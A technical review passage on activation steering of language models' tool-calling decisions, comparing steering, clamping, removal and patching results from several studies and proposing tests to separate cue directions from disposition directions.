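Esakkiraja and colleagues steered by adding or subtracting their difference of means. For each combination of model and benchmark, they tried to induce a call on 100 held-out prompts that had not led to one (injection), and to prevent it on 100 that had (suppression). At the strongest setting, these shares of the prompts flipped:

| | α | Injection | Suppression |
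|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 12 | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 12 | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 12 | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 30 | 79% | 58% |

Another table in the paper gives 45 suppression flips for Qwen3-4B on When2Call instead of 49. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction that separates true from false answers in a logic dataset, where activations have a similar size. Steering with this direction flipped no calls on any model or benchmark, so neither the size of the change nor variation between runs explains the flips from the tool-use direction. Testing several random directions would have made this control stronger.

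On When2Call, the probe's AUROC before any reasoning was above 0.90 for both models, but injection worked about a third as often on GLM-Z1-9B as on Qwen3-4B, and suppression less than a quarter as often. Part of the gap may be because the changes to GLM's activations were too small. Its injection success rate rose from 3% to 13% to 21% as the strength α went from 4 to 8 to 12, and might have kept rising at higher values. Its suppression success rate stayed between 9% and 11%, which gives no sign that a larger α would have helped.

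The flips are weaker evidence for an early decision than they look. At α = 12, the push is twelve times the gap between the two class averages. The researchers also kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning, often for hundreds of tokens, so the flips don't show that the model's state before reasoning settled the outcome. With reasoning switched off, steering at the same strength flipped only 29% of Qwen3-4B's injections and 18% of its suppressions on When2Call, which fits an effect that builds up over the reasoning. Steering only at the last prompt token would test the early state alone.

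### Turning the call rate up and down

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates*, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues built their direction from a graded label. They ranked a few thousand questions by the log-probability of the call-opening token, then subtracted the average activation of the bottom tenth from that of the top tenth. They took these tenths within each type of question, which keeps the direction from just separating arithmetic from trivia.

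Adding twice this vector at one layer raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 0.07 to 0.82, and subtracting twice the vector lowered it to 0.00. The other four models' call rates rose to 1.00 and fell to 0.00. Qwen3-4B still mostly chose suitable tools. All its calls on obscure factual questions went to search, and 99% of its calls on arithmetic problems went to the calculator. With live search, its accuracy on the factual questions rose from 0.29 to 0.56, using about 1.1 searches per question. Stronger steering began to produce malformed calls.

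The effect depended heavily on the layer. Below layer 7, even α = ±4 changed the log-probability of the call-opening token by less than 2. At layer 22, moving α from −4 to 4 changed it by 37, a factor of about 10¹⁶ in probability. The effect was erratic in later layers. At layer 27, α = −2 lowered the log-probability by 11.6, but α = −4 lowered it by only 3.9.

Subtracting the direction also suppressed calls to six tools that were not used to build it: translation, weather, unit conversion, e-mail, SQL queries and stock prices. The log-probability of a call fell by 20 to 27, and for five of the six tools this drop was larger than with a direction built from the tool's own requests. This comparison covers only suppression, which is easier than inducing calls because almost any disruption can lower the probability of a nearly certain token. Inducing calls to the unseen tools, with a random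 direction of the same length for comparison, would be a harder test.

### Why removing the direction raised the call rate

Chen and colleagues also clamped and removed the component along their direction. They measured clamp values in standard deviations from the average projection at the last prompt token, and counted calls on 150 questions:

| Projection | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
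| Unchanged | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Clamped 2 below the mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Clamped to the mean | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Clamped 2 above the mean | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Clamped 3 above the mean | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Removed (set to 0) | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Removing a "call a tool" direction increased tool calls on both models because the average projection onto it is negative. Removal sets the projection to zero, which is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean for Qwen3-4B and 1.3 above it for Gemma-4-E4B, so it pushed most prompts towards calling. The resulting call rates are consistent with those from clamping the projection at about the same positions.

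Removing the direction sets the value along it to zero. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so the result is hard to interpret unless we know where the normal values lie. Clamping to the mean is a better test of whether the model depends on differences between prompts, because it erases those differences without shifting the average. The call rate can still change. Gemma's rose from 0.37 to 0.61, and the paper's explanation is that a single value had replaced a range of values. The researchers also clamped every token to a value typical of the last prompt token, which may have disturbed earlier tokens.

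Clamping raised Qwen3-4B's call rate to only 0.16, while adding the vector raised it to 0.82. Chen and colleagues suggest that clamping removes differences between prompts that the model may need to decide whether to call a tool, whereas adding preserves them. The clamp may also have been too weak. In a normal distribution, the average of the top tenth lies 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the two groups that define the vector could be up to 3.5 standard deviations apart. Adding the vector twice could then move a prompt by up to 7 standard deviations, while the strongest clamp moves an average prompt by 3. Clamping at 5 or 7 would help decide between the two explanations.

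A further experiment tested whether the direction carries the signal that separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. Removing the direction raised Gemma's search rate from 95% to 99% on questions about obscure subjects and from 69% to 97% on questions about popular ones. The paper concludes that the direction does carry this signal, but removal pushed both rates close to 100%, where no large gap is possible. In log-odds, the gap roughly halved, from 2.1 to 1.1, and the second figure depends on only four questions on which Gemma didn't search. Clamping the activation along the direction at a value that leaves the overall search rate near 80% would be a fairer test.

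### Steering without a tidy geometry

A month earlier, in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where a single token determines whether the model calls a tool. They prompted the model to begin each step with three hash signs and a heading, such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". The deciding token is the first one after the hash signs.

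For each tool, the researchers subtracted the average activation at the hash signs of tool headings from the average at those of reasoning headings. Adding this vector should therefore suppress calls. They built the vectors from just 60 worked examples written by GPT-4o, and changed the activation only at the hash signs. On mathematics problems, the average number of calls per problem changed as follows:

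| | Unchanged | Vector added | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 | 0.56 | 4.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 | 0.35 | 2.25 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 | 0.52 | 2.66 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 | 0.13 | 2.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 | 0.82 | 4.31 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, a vector built from these headings removed 64% of calls when the model had to write its actions in JSON instead, with almost no loss of accuracy, so the effect does not depend on the literal word "Code". A vector built from the JSON format removed only 15.5% of calls when the model used headings, which shows that the direction still depends on the format.

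Activations at tool steps tended to lie on the negative side of the vector, but they were widely spread, often in two clusters, with many on the positive side. Activations at reasoning steps lay close to zero. This pattern does not fit a single axis from calling a tool to reasoning, which would put tool steps consistently on the negative side. The researchers suggest that steering works anyway because the format makes the decision depend on one token.

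The removal result is harder to explain here than in the other study. Setting a negative projection to zero moves a tool step towards reasoning, so it should reduce calls, but calls increased for every model in all three domains. The paper does not resolve this, but notes that the cosines come from conversations without steering, whereas changing a step also changes everything that follows. The study is therefore good evidence that the vector affects calls, but it does little to show that a single coordinate stores the decision.

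### Is steering just raising a token's score?

A direction might change calls without affecting how the model decides on them. At the last layer, leaving aside a final rescaling, the model computes a token's score as *u*·*h*, where *u* is the token's output direction, a fixed vector of weights. Adding α*v* changes the score by α*u*·*v*. If *v* is a difference of means, then

*u*·*v* = average score on call prompts − average score on no-call prompts

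The call-opening token almost by definition has a higher average score when the model calls a tool than when it doesn't. In the paired coding prompts of Gong and colleagues, the gap was 7.2. Adding the last-layer difference of means once would therefore raise the token's score by about 7.2, whatever else the direction represents. Since steering at the last layer is almost guaranteed to succeed, we learn little from its success.

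Wu and colleagues tested this objection for the choice of tool. Their steering direction is the average activation for a target tool minus the average for the tool the request needs. At eight depths, they compared it with three other directions of the same length: the difference between the two tools' output directions, the steering direction without its part along that difference, and a random direction. With 15 tools there are 210 ordered pairs, and these are the numbers of pairs for which the model named the target:

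| | Steering | Output difference | Steering without output part | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 37 | 101 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 187 | 210 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 123 | 69 | 103 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 188 | 210 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 63 | 9 | 60 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 165 | 210 | 1 | 1 |

At the last layer, steering works like raising the score of the tool's name. Steering with the output difference works even better, and steering fails almost completely when its output part is removed. On another version of the tool list, forcing the first token of the target tool's name succeeded on more pairs than steering did.

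In the middle layers, the output difference switches far fewer calls than the steering direction, and removing it from the steering direction barely weakens its effect. The steering direction in these layers must therefore act through later layers. The researchers chose the middle layers where steering had the largest advantage over the output difference, which biases the comparison in favour of steering, but the advantage remained when they tested other requests at the same layers.

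Their patching control uses natural differences between prompts. They took two requests for different tools and copied the difference between the requests' activations from one run into the other. They then copied only the part along the steering direction, which they had built from separate requests. In Qwen 3 4B at layer 24, the full difference closed 70% of the gap between the two tools' scores. The part along the direction closed 52%, the remainder closed 24%, and a random direction of matched length closed less than 1%. Across five models, the full difference closed at least a fifth of the gap at 29 layers. At those layers, the part along the direction had 30 to 84% of the full effect.

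Nobody appears to have run the same comparison for the choice between calling a tool and answering, although it would be simple to do with the output direction of the call-opening token. Chen and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B most reliably at layers 21 to 24, but in Wu and colleagues' test on a close relative of that model, the output difference switched only 2 of 210 pairs at layer 21. This is indirect evidence that steering at these layers does not work only by raising the call-opening token's score.

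### A cue can steer too

A direction can steer the model well before the output without representing the model's disposition. Suppose a model represents "the user asked for a tool" along some direction, and treats such a request as a reason to make a call. That direction could pass every test so far. Adding it would raise the call rate and subtracting it would lower the rate, while a random direction would do neither. The effect would extend to unseen tools, because users can ask for any tool, and it would appear in middle layers, before the output direction has much influence.

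A small model makes the problem exact. Let *q* be 1 if the user asks for a tool and 0 otherwise, let *t* be 1 if the list contains a suitable tool, and let

log-odds of a call = 4*q* + 4*t* − 6

The cue direction encodes *q*, and the disposition direction encodes the log-odds of a tool call. If the user asks for a tool but none is suitable, the log-odds are −2 and the call probability is 0.12. Adding 1 to *q* raises the log-odds to 2 and the probability to 0.88. Adding 4 to the log-odds directly has the same result, so we cannot distinguish the two directions by measuring call rates under steering.

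Patching can, if we choose prompts in which the request and the behaviour come apart:

| Intervention | Call probability before | After, cue direction | After, disposition direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to a prompt that asks for a tool but lists no suitable one | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Patch that prompt from one with the same request and a suitable tool | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Patch a prompt with a suitable tool but no request for it from the first prompt | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

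In the second row, both prompts have the same value of *q*, so patching the cue changes nothing. In the third row, the prompts have different requests but the same log-odds, so patching the disposition changes nothing. Gong and colleagues crossed verbs with tools, and their prompts include real pairs for the second row, because Qwen3-8B's calls on "Review" requests depended almost entirely on which tool was listed.

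The text a model writes under steering also doesn't show whether the vector changed its understanding of the user or its disposition to call a tool. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B on the request to play a children's song, the model reinterpreted the request in its reasoning as one that the volume tool might satisfy, then set the volume to 100. The vector could have caused the new interpretation directly, or it could have raised the disposition to call, with the model reinterpreting the request to justify the call. Two judge models sorted such cases into categories. They agreed on 58 of the successful injections on When2Call and placed 53 of these in a category for invented facts, default values or user intent, which includes both possibilities.

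### Steering, then asking about the cue

A second way to separate the two is to change the model's activations and then ask it about the cue. Sun and Kazakov (2026) did something similar with Qwen3.5-27B in *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse*. The model had to choose the cheapest option that met a rule, for example that the user had permission to book it. For each case, they trained a vector that made the model choose as if the permissions (or, in other cases, the times) were different.

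The vectors changed the model's choices without changing the eligibility judgements those choices should depend on. With the two ways of choosing training examples, correct choices under the new conditions rose from 35 to 119 of 128, and from 33 to 114. But when the researchers asked in a separate run whether an option was eligible, the vectors didn't change a single token of the answers, and only 24 and 23 of 128 were correct under the new conditions. Stating the new conditions in the prompt raised these counts to 96 and 99, so the question could detect a real change.

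An unchanged answer can also mean that the edit came too late in the network to affect how the model processed the question. Sun and Kazakov applied their vector after block 60 of 64, so most of what the model had stored about the prompt did not change. When they replaced the stored state from the earlier blocks with the state from a prompt with the other conditions, correct answers rose from 94 to 408 of 512. A test for tool calls therefore needs a known cue direction that changes the answer when we add it at the same layer and tokens.

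The full test would combine these parts:

1. Fit a candidate direction to call labels, and a cue direction to labels for whether the user asked for a tool, on prompts where the two labels often disagree.
2. Patch each direction between prompts with the same request but different behaviour, and between prompts with different requests but the same behaviour.
3. Add each direction while the model reads the request. Then stop the edit and ask, in a separate run, whether the user asked for a tool. Ask the opposite question as well, in case the direction only makes the model say yes more often.
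4. Add the cue direction at an early layer, and at a later layer clamp the candidate direction to the value it had without the edit.

A disposition direction should change tool calls in the first kind of patch but not in the second, and it should not change the answers about the request. In the last step, holding the direction fixed should block most of the extra calls the cue would otherwise cause, because the cue has to act through the disposition.

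If two directions overlap, adding one also moves the activation along the other, so we should subtract the shared part first. This is unnecessary for directions that are nearly orthogonal, like the late-layer need and call directions that Cheng and colleagues found.

The test only covers cues we think to include. In the small model, for example, a direction that carries only *t* (whether a suitable tool is available) would pass the patching test in the second row of the table. To detect this, we would need further pairs that keep the tool list fixed and change the behaviour by other means. We would also need pairs that do the same for any other cue we suspect.

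### When a probe predicts calls but does not steer

The opposite result, a probe that predicts well but has little effect when we add its direction, is just as easy to misread. The probe may have found a cue that the model ignores. But the heading study has a case where the problem was the choice of vector. On Llama-3.1-70B, Chen and colleagues compared five directions of equal length, all meant to suppress code calls, on 200 mathematics problems:

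| Direction | AUROC for code against reasoning headings | Calls per problem when added |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Difference of means, rescaled by each coordinate's variance | 0.961 | 0.405 |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

The linear probe separated the headings perfectly, but adding its direction left about five times as many tool calls as adding the difference of means. We would expect this if the probe's weights are a filter and the difference of means is closer to the pattern. If we had tried only the probe's weights, we could have wrongly concluded that the model makes little use of the information.

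Steering may also fail because the layer or token is wrong. We can check this by patching the whole activation from a prompt that leads to a call into one that does not. If the call rate stays the same, no change of natural size along a direction at that layer and token could have raised it. When Wu and colleagues patched the full difference between tools in Qwen 3 4B, they closed only 2% of the gap at layer 18 but 69% at layer 23. A failed attempt to steer at layer 18 would therefore be weak evidence against the direction.

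If patching the full activation changes the model's behaviour but patching only the component along the direction does not, the evidence that the direction doesn't affect behaviour is much stronger. It is still not conclusive, because the model may carry the same information along several directions, and later layers may make up for a change in one of them. We can test for this by patching several directions together.

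A probe that fails this test can still be a good monitor, as long as the cue it detects keeps predicting tool calls on the prompts where we use it. But it would be a poor choice for controlling the model, and its accuracy would be more likely to fall when the relationship between the cue and tool calls changes.
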